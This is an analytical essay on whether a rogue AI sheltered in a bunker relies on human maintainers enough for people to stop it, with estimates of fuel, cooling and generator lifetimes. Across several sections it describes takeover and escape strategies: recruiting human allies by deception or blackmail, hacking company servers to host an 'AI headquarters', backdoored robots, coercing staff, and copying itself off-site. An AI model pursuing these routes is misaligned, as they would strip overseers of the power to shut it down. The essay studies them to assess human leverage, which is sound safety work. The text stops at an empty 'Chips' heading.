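# Whether a sheltered rogue AI's need for human maintainers gives people a reliable lever over it

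## What a sheltered AI needs from people

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against what its developers and users intend. People could probably switch one off in an ordinary data centre by cutting the power or wrecking the computers. A sheltered AI is a rogue AI whose computers are in a buried or guarded facility that outsiders cannot easily enter or destroy, which makes it much harder to switch off.

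A sheltered data centre still needs people to supply its fuel, mend its pumps and make its chips. These maintainers include the crew on site and everyone outside who provides fuel, parts and chips. Their lever is the power they might have to stop the AI, or change its behaviour, by withholding their work or supplies. Writers on AI risk disagree about how far anyone could rely on that lever, and much of the disagreement is about what exactly such a site needs, and from whom.

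### Why a rogue AI might be behind walls

The scenario is hypothetical, but an AI would not have to build its own shelter, because states have begun to protect large computing sites for their own reasons. In early March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that the strikes knocked the sites offline and disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, and an Iranian news agency gave that as the reason for hitting Bahrain. Amazon declined to comment on the claim.

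The Emirati government has since reconsidered a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (September 2026). Officials are likely to spread the project over several locations. They are also considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive computing, such as the military's, inside mountains, with drone and missile interceptors, blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish how close the plans were to final. G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, said work was progressing as planned.

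The United States is moving to put data centres on military land. Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026) describes a 2025 executive order that told the Department of Defense to lease land to private data centre developers, and the department's May 2026 request for a further $30 billion to build very large data centres. An assistant secretary of the Army wrote that the battlefield now begins "in mines, factories, power plants, laboratories, data centers, and logistics networks." In November 2026 the Army invited proposals for power plants, with optional data centres, at nine bases. Its first preference for the data centres is secure buildings that can handle classified work, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026).

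A fence around an Army base gives far less protection than a mountain vault, but vaults are still rare. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, calls the data bunker a specialised niche and an expensive solution. Still, governments that regard AI as a weapon, and that fear sabotage or air strikes by a rival, have an obvious motive to build more. A state might install an AI in a bunker for military work and then lose control of it. Or an AI from elsewhere might get in by hacking or with the help of human allies, in search of what Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, calls an "AI headquarters". In both cases, the state's defences against enemy missiles would stand between the AI and the people trying to shut it down.

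### What such a site uses up

A sheltered AI first needs electricity, in quantities that are hard to hide or to bring in by truck. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi project is a 1-gigawatt cluster. Mother Jones cites local reporting that a data centre planned for Army land in Texas could need more power than the city of El Paso. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models can be copied and chips smuggled, but a deployment of hundreds of megawatts stays in place because it needs land, grid access, transformers, substations, cooling and people to operate it.

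TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* describes the energy supply at two of the nine Army sites. At Tooele Army Depot in Utah, an outside utility provides the transmission service and the pipeline company Enbridge runs an eight-inch gas line to the base. Fort Bragg in North Carolina gets its electricity through Duke Energy and its gas through Piedmont Natural Gas. Developers must supply emergency power to the host base within an hour of a grid failure and keep it up for at least 14 days, and the Army favours bids that can manage up to 90. That requirement covers the base, but not necessarily the data centre. The need for outside supplies also depends on the kind of plant. The Army will consider gas turbines, which stop when the gas stops, but also solar panels with storage and advanced nuclear reactors, which don't need a steady stream of deliveries.

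Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the site needs cooling for as long as it computes. The Army is asking for a "power usage effectiveness" of 1.15 or less in the large AI data centres. This is the site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, so at 1.15 a site with 100 megawatts of computers draws another 15 for cooling and everything else. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Kahn quotes, said that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. Some cooling designs also use a lot of water, which several of the Army sites are badly placed to supply. The land on offer at Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky has no water distribution, and contaminated groundwater restricts drilling at Tooele.

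Chillers, generators, turbines, transformers and computers also contain parts that wear out. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, lasts about five to seven years in normal service. A site that could tolerate a shrinking stock of working chips would keep running for longer than that.

Last, the site needs skilled people. IEEE Spectrum reported a survey of more than 600 data centre operators by the Uptime Institute, which inspects and rates data centres. Only 14 percent would trust an AI system to change equipment configurations, even if it had been trained on years of historical data, and about one in three would trust AI to control the equipment. The survey measured trust, and a rogue AI would be unlikely to wait for permission, but the results suggest that most operators still leave control of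 the equipment, and the knowledge it requires, to people.

### Running, repairing and renewing

Sorting these needs by kind of work is useful because each kind depends on a different group of people, and losing it would hurt the AI on a different timescale.

A crew runs the site from day to day, watching the alarms and keeping the generators fuelled and the coolant moving, while gas and electricity companies supply the site. On a military base, the crew could be civilians. Nieberg (2026), in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*, reports that the Army has conditionally chosen investment firms to build, operate and manage data centres at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which would put private companies' employees inside a military perimeter. If the crew stopped work and nothing replaced them, the site could soon be in trouble.

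Repairing the site takes parts made elsewhere. A well-stocked storeroom lets the crew do much of the repair work alone for a while, but somebody has to manufacture the replacement stock. The suppliers may not be in friendly countries. When a member of Congress proposed banning Chinese-built components from data centres on military bases, the Army objected that this would be an "unworkable standard" and would drive commercial partners away. That objection would be odd unless developers rely on Chinese parts to some real extent, though we can learn little from it about which parts.

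Replacing the site's computers and power plant once they are beyond repair takes an enormous number of people. In her newsletter, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, sketches the chain for chips. Some people mine high-purity quartz, others make silicon wafers from it, others etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print the circuits using light), and others put up the buildings and power stations. AI Impacts calls the supply chain for leading GPUs one of the most complicated ever created, with only a few key firms at each step and the steps in different parts of the world. Much of the knowledge is unwritten, since engineers pass it on through apprenticeship.

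Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She gave the figure in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee published in Asterisk magazine, and said she would like somebody to map the whole chain and count. Lee disagreed with her on a great deal but did not dispute the number. He expects it to be large because the work has to be done in so many places. If a process needs ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the part of the job that machines cannot, just as somebody has to go up the telephone pole or into the crawl space with the fibre-optic cable. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, added that it is hard to say where the industries that supply AI end and the rest of the economy begins.

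A sheltered site would need only a tiny fraction of the world's chips, but making even a modest batch of advanced chips takes most of the same supply chain, including the mine, the wafer plant, the lithography machines and people who know how to run them. Lee thought it quite possible that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that firms will have trained AI systems on much of the industry's unwritten knowledge by then, because automating those jobs is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

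An AI could do without a crew and still depend on the chip industry. If robots patrolled the halls, refueled the generators and replaced dead circuit boards, the computers would keep running after the whole crew went home. But the robots would be using up a finite stock of boards, and once it ran out, new ones would have to come from factories that people run. The robots would therefore protect the AI from people trying to stop it within a week, but not from people prepared to wait years.

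### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra calls an AI that no longer has any of these needs "self-sufficient AI", a term she defined in January 2026. It refers to a population of AI systems together with its chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if, should every human suddenly die, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely."

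Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term whose meaning people dispute. Self-sufficiency depends on what people and machines have built as well as on what AI is able to do. Cotra's example is an AI that could operate power stations through robots while humans still do that job. If the humans died, the AI would have the skill but not the robots, and it might not get them built in time to save the grid, though she allows that it might find some creative way out. She expects the gap between ability and deployment to be short, a couple of years at most, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate. Lee is much more sceptical, and the two forecasts for reaching the milestone are decades apart.

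The definition also includes more than a sheltered AI needs. Cotra's milestone covers both the work of avoiding a shutdown, which is maintenance, repair and eventual replacement, and the work of growing. An AI that meant only to keep running inside its mountain would need the maintenance but could skip the growth. There are also many stages short of the full milestone. Cotra and Lee discussed an AI that gets by with a small number of unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee thought something like this could arrive a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but with tens of millions of people rather than the thousand Cotra had suggested. Cotra thinks the number matters enormously, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced or willing helpers could be enough. She also expects a period in which nobody can say how replaceable the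 last few human workers are.

### Leaving, blockading and bargaining

The AI's need for people gives them leverage over it only if they withhold something it needs. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. People can withhold what the AI needs in three ways.

The maintainers inside can leave, which would disrupt the site without an army, as long as they are able and willing to go. People outside can instead blockade the site by closing the gas line, cutting the grid connection and stopping deliveries of parts and chips. A blockade does not depend on anyone inside, but governments or supply companies have to agree to it and keep it up. People can also threaten either action and try to bargain, for instance by offering to keep the fuel coming if the AI gives up some weapon or lets inspectors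 in. Unlike a walkout or a blockade, a threat only works if the AI has some reason to keep running. AI Impacts points out that an AI without long-term goals might not care whether it dooms itself. Such an AI would ignore the threat, although a real walkout would still stop its computers.

The cutoff is the moment when people stop serving and supplying the site, by leaving it, blockading it or both. Two lengths of time are measured from then. Breakdown time is how long the site can keep the AI working on what it already has, and replacement time is how long the AI still needs before machines can do what the maintainers did. The cutoff stops the AI before machines can take over if breakdown time is shorter than replacement time; otherwise it comes too late. The answer may differ by kind of work, since an AI might be a month away from robots that can refuel a generator and decades away from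 making a chip.

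## Three views on whether that need can be used against the AI

Cotra, Lee and AI Impacts agree that today's AI systems would not outlast the people who look after them. Some writers think this need for people tightly limits what a rogue AI could do. Others think a capable AI would overcome this limit by finding willing helpers or learning to manage without people. Cotra thinks the limit is real today but weakens as firms automate.

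### Killing everyone as suicide

The clearest statement of the first view is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that an AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay from 2022, he wrote that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, accepted this scenario but argued that the AI would lose too, because nobody would be left to run the power stations, replace broken parts or make new chips. "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI," he wrote, where TAI stands for transformative AI, a system powerful enough to remake society.

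The argument only works if the AI cares about its own future. Heninger takes that assumption from the people he is answering. On their account, an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to stay running and gather resources, because both help it pursue the goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it is also the usual explanation of why an AI might want people out of the way. So an AI with the usual motive for killing everybody also has a motive for not doing it too early, and an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to do it at all. Heninger does not rule out that an AI might kill people and then itself, as some humans do, but he thinks this is less of a problem than an intelligent being that kills to increase its power.

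Heninger grants that a very capable AI might work out how to run the power stations and chip factories by itself. But it couldn't be confident of this without trying, and an AI that killed everyone first would be risking its whole future on skills it had never used. Better robots wouldn't remove that risk. Most people have hands that can do anything a chip engineer's can, but they would be useless in a chip factory without long training.

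The AI might try to practise maintaining itself first, but Heninger argues that people would notice. It may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but he thinks it should be much easier to tell whether it is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electricity grid. People might set such a test themselves, for instance by asking the AI to design self-replicating machines, but he considers that request obviously dangerous.

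The AI's remaining option is to keep the right people alive and get them to work, by force or persuasion, until it has learned their skills. Heninger concedes that this could succeed. But the AI would need all the relevant people to cooperate, and they live all over the world and probably disagree about politics. He thinks getting their cooperation would be much harder than winning over a small group that the AI had chosen.

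One reader complained that Heninger had never tried to plan from the AI's side, and so had missed obvious partial solutions and overstated its problems. The complaint has some force, especially against the claim about testing. An AI would not have to rehearse its whole supply chain in secret if companies were paying it to learn the work piece by piece, as Cotra expects them to. The tests would then be in plain view, but they would protect people only if somebody treated them as a warning, and most people would see them as ordinary business.

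### Physical work and survivors

Lee reached a similar position by thinking about manual work. He wrote in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that few if any robots had the dexterity for jobs such as fixing overhead power lines or replacing failing servers. A rogue AI would start without a workforce, infrastructure or natural resources, and he thinks no amount of intelligence makes up for that.

In the comments, Lee imagined an AI trying to carry out Karnofsky's suggestion of developing enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He supposed it had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. Almost everywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The people it hired would work out that they were making killer robots, and some of them would tell the government. On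 a deserted island, it would have to build ports and airports before factories, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make small arms, but a global war also takes heavy equipment. Lee allowed that a superintelligent AI might think of something he hadn't.

These obstacles matter most to an AI that has to build its base from nothing. An AI in a bunker that a government had already built, with guards and regular fuel deliveries, would avoid most of them, but it would face them as soon as it tried to bring in machinery for a robot factory. Lee gives a good reason to doubt that a sheltered AI could grow quickly without anyone noticing, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could get a shelter.

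Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, came to the question of maintainers by studying how AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published the results in 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, and Michael Vermeer summarised them in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. They concluded that using all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, that a combination of pathogens could plausibly come close to killing everyone, and that a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI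 to bring about, though not impossible.

The team identified four things that an AI would need: extinction as an objective; control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants; the ability to persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing for long enough; and the ability to carry on without people to support it. The researchers concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

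The last requirement exists because the final few people are hard to kill. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Isolated communities would cut off outside contact. So the AI would have to keep hunting for survivors after the society that ran its power stations had begun to collapse.

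The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that an AI that had gained control over people could order some of them to kill the rest, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. It adds that the AI would not need to hurry, since it would probably stay in control for as long as it liked. If so, it could keep its maintainers until it had replaced them, and RAND's fourth requirement would only delay the AI.

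A sheltered AI would have less time to spare, however. A commenter on Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay pointed out that an AI that waits quietly gives people time to build other powerful AIs, any of which might attack it first. An AI that already ruled the world could forbid rivals, but one in a bunker could not stop outsiders from building them.

Heninger, Vermeer and Cotra all think that an AI must be able to run without people before it can safely kill everyone. That is a good reason to doubt that an AI would cause sudden extinction soon. It matters much less for an AI that leaves its maintainers alive and at work, as a sheltered AI presumably would.

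### The AI headquarters

Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes addresses the objection that people could switch off the servers. He thinks this would make things harder for a group of hostile AIs but ultimately shouldn't be much comfort. His argument requires only a great many AIs that can each do what a skilled person can do from a computer, not AIs that are far cleverer than people.

He gets the number by comparing the computing power needed to train an AI with the computing power needed to run it. In his simplified example, which uses estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, training takes about 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 calculations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each.

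These AIs would need a headquarters, by which he means property where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build robots. He admits that his ideas for how they might get one are speculative, and most involve people. The AIs could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or a sincere promise of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. They could give those allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies could rent servers and buy land. Because the site would officially belong to people, the authorities might not realise what it was. Alternatively, the AIs could exploit security holes in a company's servers and fake signs of profitable work, so that the company hosted the headquarters without knowing it. AIs that already operated an army's drones might defend a piece of territory themselves or make a deal with a government.

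Karnofsky's argument doesn't rely on the headquarters staying secret, because he expects the AIs there to gather weapons and allies until people hesitate to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many fairly small countries. People might realise that the AIs wanted autonomy and were doing some unethical things, yet still be unsure how serious the threat was. Even if the threat became clear, a huge population of AIs could live in a small space, possibly underground, or spread across many sites. Meanwhile, people allied with the AIs, or unaware of what they were involved in, could be making robots with hidden back doors that let the AIs take control.

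The essay barely covers fuel, spare parts or repairs. It implies that the AIs' human allies would handle them, and an AI with willing suppliers does not face a cutoff. People who don't know they are working for a rogue AI won't stop work either. A reader of Lee's Understanding AI essay cited Amazon warehouses, where workers mostly take items off shelves and pack them as the software directs. A rogue AI that took over the software could ship whatever it wanted without the workers knowing. Another reader observed that anyone with a remote job can use their pay to hire strangers in cities they will never visit, and that an AI could do the same.

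Keeping helpers unaware that they work for the AI would protect a secret headquarters better than a besieged one. Once governments had identified a bunker as hostile, a lorry driver delivering diesel there would know who it was for. The AI could still deceive people further back in the supply chain, for instance by ordering parts through front companies, but every delivery would have to reach a gate that people were watching.

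### Starting again from scavenged parts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that an AI could survive without any people. He imagines that everyone dies at once, leaving one AI about as smart as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. Whenever the robots scavenge another chip and solar panel, the AI can start another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair one another.

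Byrnes doubts the equipment would fail quickly. Solar panels last about 30 years, and he believes chips could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. Ordinary houses contain usable chips, and he thinks big data centres hold hundreds of millions more. The robots could be crude. Students have built machines for about $20,000 that can already vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal when someone operates them remotely.

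He accepts that the AIs would take a long time to run a chip industry by themselves, but says they would have as long as they needed. Their industry could also be much simpler than ours, which firms have designed to keep costs down. He suggests electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits with a beam of electrons. It can draw finer detail than the best light-based machines, and he says the equipment is far easier to build, but it is too slow to compete commercially. AIs with no competitors could make up for this by building millions of the machines.

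Byrnes was answering a commenter who thought that the power grid would fail within days, and that robots and chips cut off from modern industry would stop working within weeks or months. The commenter had earlier guessed that a recovery would take at least 300 years, because the surviving AIs would have very little computing power and the most accessible natural resources are already gone. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panels so that the grid wouldn't matter. The commenter had missed this, and agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly. The commenter still made the narrower claim that the delay is valuable because it gives people time to act while the AI needs them.

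Readers of the Cold Takes essay had a similar argument. One said that an AI hadn't won until it could support the whole human economy with robots, since otherwise it would shut down along with everything else. Another replied that it only needed to survive, and could live on existing chips and scrap metal for 30 years before it had to make anything like a new chip. The first reader then lowered the requirement to an economy about the size of one city's, with robots to staff the power stations, drive and refuel the lorries and run a robot factory. That would still take many thousands of humanlike robots, perhaps a million, which the reader considered far beyond current technology.

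Much of this depends on how much computing power the AI needs. Byrnes has in mind a future AI that can match a person with about one chip. The commenter expected the first such AIs to need far more, so a few solar panels and a pair of robots would not be enough.

Byrnes's scenario also assumes that nobody is left to interfere. That makes it a strong answer to Heninger, who was asking whether an AI could survive after killing everybody, but a weaker answer to somebody who proposes a blockade. A sheltered AI's robots could scavenge freely only within its own site, and would have to collect any other chips and solar panels from land that hostile people controlled.

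Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that a sufficiently intelligent system with something like internet access would have little trouble making itself independent of human infrastructure. In his example, the AI orders custom proteins from a laboratory and persuades somebody to mix them. The mixture forms microscopic machines, which then build better ones. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

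If he is right about the microscopic machines, it hardly matters how long a bunker's spare parts would last. Cotra and Lee discussed a version of this route, in which a superintelligent AI directs laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra would not call it very improbable. Lee agreed that a smart enough AI would probably come up with something, but thought it might take decades. The commenter who argued with Byrnes was also willing to grant such technology, but expected it to take at least a year of physical experiments. During that time the AI would still need a laboratory and somebody to supply it, so the lever would last for at least a while even on a fairly pessimistic view of the technology.

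### A lever that shrinks

Cotra doesn't conclude that people are safe until AI is self-sufficient. An AI could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it lacks, perhaps in secret, as a misaligned AI does in the scenario *AI 2027*. She therefore suggests asking how a given AI would try to reduce its need for people, and watching for signs that it is doing so. She would also track the shrinking number of people AI systems depend on.

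The sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 paper *Power-Dependence Relations* describes how power works between people and groups. Its central claim is that party A's power over party B equals B's dependence on A. By power, Emerson meant the amount of resistance A could overcome in B. B's dependence on A goes up with how much B wants the things A controls, and down with how easily B can get them elsewhere.

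The maintainers' leverage is as strong as the AI's need for them, so it weakens each time the AI gains another way to get the same work done. If a robot learned to change a pump, for example, the maintainers would have less power even if they were as skilled, well organised and angry as before. This is why Cotra can agree with Heninger about the present and still expect his argument to stop holding eventually.

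The maintainers might also depend on the AI for their pay, or for their safety if it controlled weapons. Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power the power advantage. If the AI could easily hurt its maintainers, they might have no power advantage, even if it couldn't last a month without them.

Emerson also described four ways the weaker party in an unequal relationship can reduce the imbalance, and each has a counterpart in a bunker. The weaker party can learn to want less, as an AI would if it switched off most of its computers. It can find other sources of what it needs, such as robots, a new crew or a site in another country. It can give the stronger party a greater stake in the relationship, which for an AI might mean paying its staff extravagantly or convincing them that their work was historic. And it can cut off the stronger party's alternatives, most crudely by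 locking the doors.

People could respond by keeping the AI's alternatives to human maintainers scarce. A reader of Understanding AI proposed banning robots with human dexterity, partly to protect jobs and partly to "make sure the computers still need us to maintain them." Another reader preferred to allow repair robots as long as a person on site controlled them, with one operator for up to ten machines. The objection was that any such rule would have to work worldwide, and that dexterous hands are easier to detect than a wireless connection. A further reader thought the idea would sacrifice too much productivity. Lee would rather keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure than try to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. His approach would preserve the lever for longer, but governments would have to resist the firms that, on Cotra's account, will race to automate as soon as they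 can.

### From needing people to being stopped by them

Even if Heninger is right that a sheltered AI would need human maintainers for many years, people wouldn't necessarily be able to stop it. Unpopular governments need farmers, engineers and tax collectors, yet some last for decades because those people don't all stop work at once. An AI would depend on its maintainers as a group but might hardly depend on any one of them. A technician who walked out alone would be easy to replace and might risk a great deal for nothing.

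Emerson's definition allows for this, because it measures the resistance that one side could potentially overcome. To get from potential power to a computer that has actually stopped, the argument needs five further premises:

1. The site's stores run out soon.
2. The staff would leave.
3. Outsiders would cut the site off and hold.
4. Robots cannot take over first.
5. The AI has nowhere else to go.

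The claim about stores is that breakdown time is short, meaning shorter than replacement time and short enough that the people outside don't lose patience first. A site with ten years of stores would still shut down eventually, but that is a long time to maintain a siege, and the AI could do a lot of damage from inside in the meantime. It could also stretch its stores by doing less, so whether breakdown time is short enough depends partly on how much computing the AI needs to remain dangerous.

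The staff will leave only if they know what they are serving, want to stop, and are physically able to get out. The AI can try to prevent this by deceiving them, rewarding or threatening them, or locking them in. Whether they leave also affects how long supplies last under a blockade, because a loyal crew can patch pumps and salvage parts from broken machines, while an empty site has only its automatic systems.

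Outsiders have to act as well, because an AI that lost its crew but kept its gas line and deliveries could hire another one. The companies and governments along the supply routes have to maintain the cutoff while the AI bargains, threatens or offers one of them a private deal. Karnofsky's prediction that people would hesitate to attack a headquarters casts doubt on whether they would do this. The blockade might never begin if the government that owned the bunker still thought the AI was useful or under control.

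The time robots need to take over has to be compared with breakdown time. Stores that last two years are plenty if robots can take over in one, but far too little if robots need ten. Byrnes disputes both premises, arguing that existing equipment would last for decades and that a few clumsy robots would be enough to start with. Heninger defends the premise about robots by arguing that an AI couldn't trust skills it hadn't tested. But his point is weaker after a cutoff than before it, because an AI facing certain shutdown would have much less to lose from relying on untested skills than one that was free to wait.

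Even a perfect siege stops only the computers inside the bunker. If the AI had copied itself to other machines, or had other headquarters as Karnofsky suggests, it would carry on elsewhere. The siege might still help if the bunker held most of the AI's computing power, but people would have to find the remaining copies without knowing how many there were.

The argument doesn't depend equally on every premise, since either a long blockade or a mass walkout might be enough without the other. But anyone relying on all five would need to be very confident of each one. If, for illustration, each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. In practice the premises are probably linked, because an AI that was good enough to run a repair crew of robots would probably also be good at winning over its staff and getting copies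 of itself out. Such links would raise the combined chance above 33 percent, though never above the 80 percent chance of a single premise. They would also mean that when the lever failed, it would tend to fail in several ways at once.

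## How long stored fuel and parts would last

The first of the five premises is that the site's stores would run out soon. An AI that expected a cutoff might stock up beforehand, but whether that would work depends on which need fails first, since extra fuel is no use once the coolant pumps have seized. If the crew walked out of a diesel-powered data centre running at full power, a generator would probably break down within days, and the fuel would run out within weeks or months. A cooling failure could stop the computers within minutes at any point. Most of the chips would still work years later.

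An AI could make fuel and parts last longer by load shedding, which means switching off most of the site's equipment. The fuel limit would no longer apply if the site made its own electricity.

### Fuel

Consider a site that draws 10 megawatts, cooling included. That is small for a new AI data centre, and the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus would be a hundred times larger. Cummins' *Generator set data sheet*, for a large diesel model, lists fuel use of 446 litres an hour at a continuous output of 1,680 kilowatts, or about 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. Six of these generators would cover the site, and together they would burn:

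10,000 kW × 0.27 litres per kWh = 2,700 litres an hour

That comes to about 1.9 million litres a month and 24 million litres a year. A year's supply would fill nearly ten Olympic swimming pools. A 1-gigawatt site would need about 2.4 billion litres a year.

The US Army, Navy and Air Force require only one to two weeks of backup power at their bases, according to *Emergency Diesel Generator Backup Power Systems for Military Bases*, a summary from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Two weeks would take about 900,000 litres at the 10-megawatt site, and the 90 days that the Army favours in its current bids would take nearly 6 million. An AI that took over an existing site would therefore probably start with weeks of fuel. A year's worth would take around 800 lorry loads of 30,000 litres each, and tanks to store it. Governments keep far more oil than that in strategic reserves, so the quantity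 isn't impossible, but somebody would have to order it, and people might ask why.

Stored diesel also degrades. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions' *Diesel Fuel Long Term Storage and Treatment* (2009), a guide to maintaining standby generators at an American nuclear site, gives low-sulphur diesel containing a little biodiesel a life of about four months without additives. Even with stabilisers, the fuel becomes highly prone to breaking down after a year. It reacts with oxygen to form particles and gums, and microbes grow where it meets water at the bottom of the tank. Either the deposits or the microbes can plug the filters and ruin the fuel injectors. Staff are supposed to sample the bottom of the tank every month, drain off water, add chemicals that kill microbes, and test for particles every quarter.

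This advice is for people who need an engine to start at the first attempt, and older fuel would often still burn. A site running at full power on a year's supply would also burn the average litre only six months after the cutoff. So a year of fuel looks feasible for a site that keeps treating it. A five-year supply would be much riskier, especially as the guide describes the rate of decay as unpredictable.

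### Cooling

At the power usage effectiveness of 1.15 that the Army wants, the 10-megawatt site's computers would give off about 8.7 megawatts of heat. In a hall with 50,000 cubic metres of air, that would be enough to warm the air by one degree every seven seconds if the cooling stopped. The racks, the walls and any chilled water would absorb some of the heat and slow the rise, but the computers would probably still have to slow down or switch off within minutes.

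Cooling rarely causes trouble while people look after it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions to a training job that ran on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. Cooling failures caused two of them, or 0.3 percent. This is only weak evidence about an abandoned site, because Meta has technicians who change filters, mend leaks and repair chillers before a job stops. The count would also miss a pump failure if a spare took over and the job kept running.

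Losing some of its cooling would damage a site more slowly. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, a blog post by Goedecke, draws on a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Fans pushed cold air through its cabinets from the bottom. Over 90 percent of the GPUs in the coolest section, nearest the cold air, survived for six years, compared with over 60 percent of those furthest from it. A site that lost half its chillers might therefore be able to keep going if it ran fewer chips or accepted that they would wear out faster.

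### Power equipment

Generators can break down before their fuel runs out. Planners often consider only the fuel, which Marqusee and Stringer (2023) warn in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems* can lead to gross errors, particularly in long outages. They recommend assuming that a diesel generator runs for an average of 1,100 hours, or about 46 days, per failure. If failures come at a steady rate, the chance that a generator is still running after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/1,100), or about 74 percent after two weeks and 52 percent after 30 days.

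The 10-megawatt site needs all six of its generators at full load. With all six running, the first breakdown would come after about eight days on average, and there would be about 48 in a year. The yearly number is only a rough guide, because Marqusee and Stringer meant their figure for outages of up to two weeks. Their figure also assumes good maintenance, which a walkout would end. In *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security* (2020), Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket estimated that a well-maintained generator had an 80 percent chance of lasting two weeks, while a poorly maintained one had an 80 percent chance of lasting 12 hours and was unlikely to last more than a few days.

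Spare generators would help, and so would linking the generators so that they could share the load. Marqusee and colleagues modelled military bases whose linked network had one more generator than it needed. Over a two-week outage, such a network was almost certain to keep the most important quarter of the base's load running, because operators could disconnect everything else. But every building would then depend on the same cables, switches and control software. A failure of the main switchgear, which connects and isolates circuits, could cut power to the computers even while several generators still worked.

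Solar power would remove the need for stored fuel. Marqusee and Stringer report that solar systems average 13,500 hours between failures, or about a year and a half, if they have a single central inverter, which converts the panels' output into the type of current the grid uses. Systems with several inverters average up to 300,000 hours, or about 34 years. Lithium-ion batteries average more than 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. pv magazine's *Solar-plus-storage outperforms diesel in US military survival analysis* (2023) reports a National Renewable Energy Laboratory estimate that solar panels with two weeks of storage would have a better than 95 percent chance of lasting 14 days, compared with about 80 percent for diesel.

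Solar panels have to be outdoors, where people could smash them or cut the cables, and they take up a lot of room. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, cites an estimate of about 5,600 square metres of panels for each megawatt of computing in an orbit with nearly constant sunlight. At that rate, 10 megawatts would need 56,000 square metres in orbit. A site of the same size on the ground would need several times that area because of nights and clouds, plus enough batteries to last the night.

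A reactor could sit inside the mountain and run for a year or more on one load of fuel. It would still need working pumps, valves and turbines, and trained people to operate it. Closing a gas line would do much less harm to an AI with a reactor, but a walkout by the reactor's operators might hurt it more than a walkout by people who refill diesel tanks. With solar or nuclear power, the time until breakdown depends on parts and crew rather than on fuel.

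### Chips

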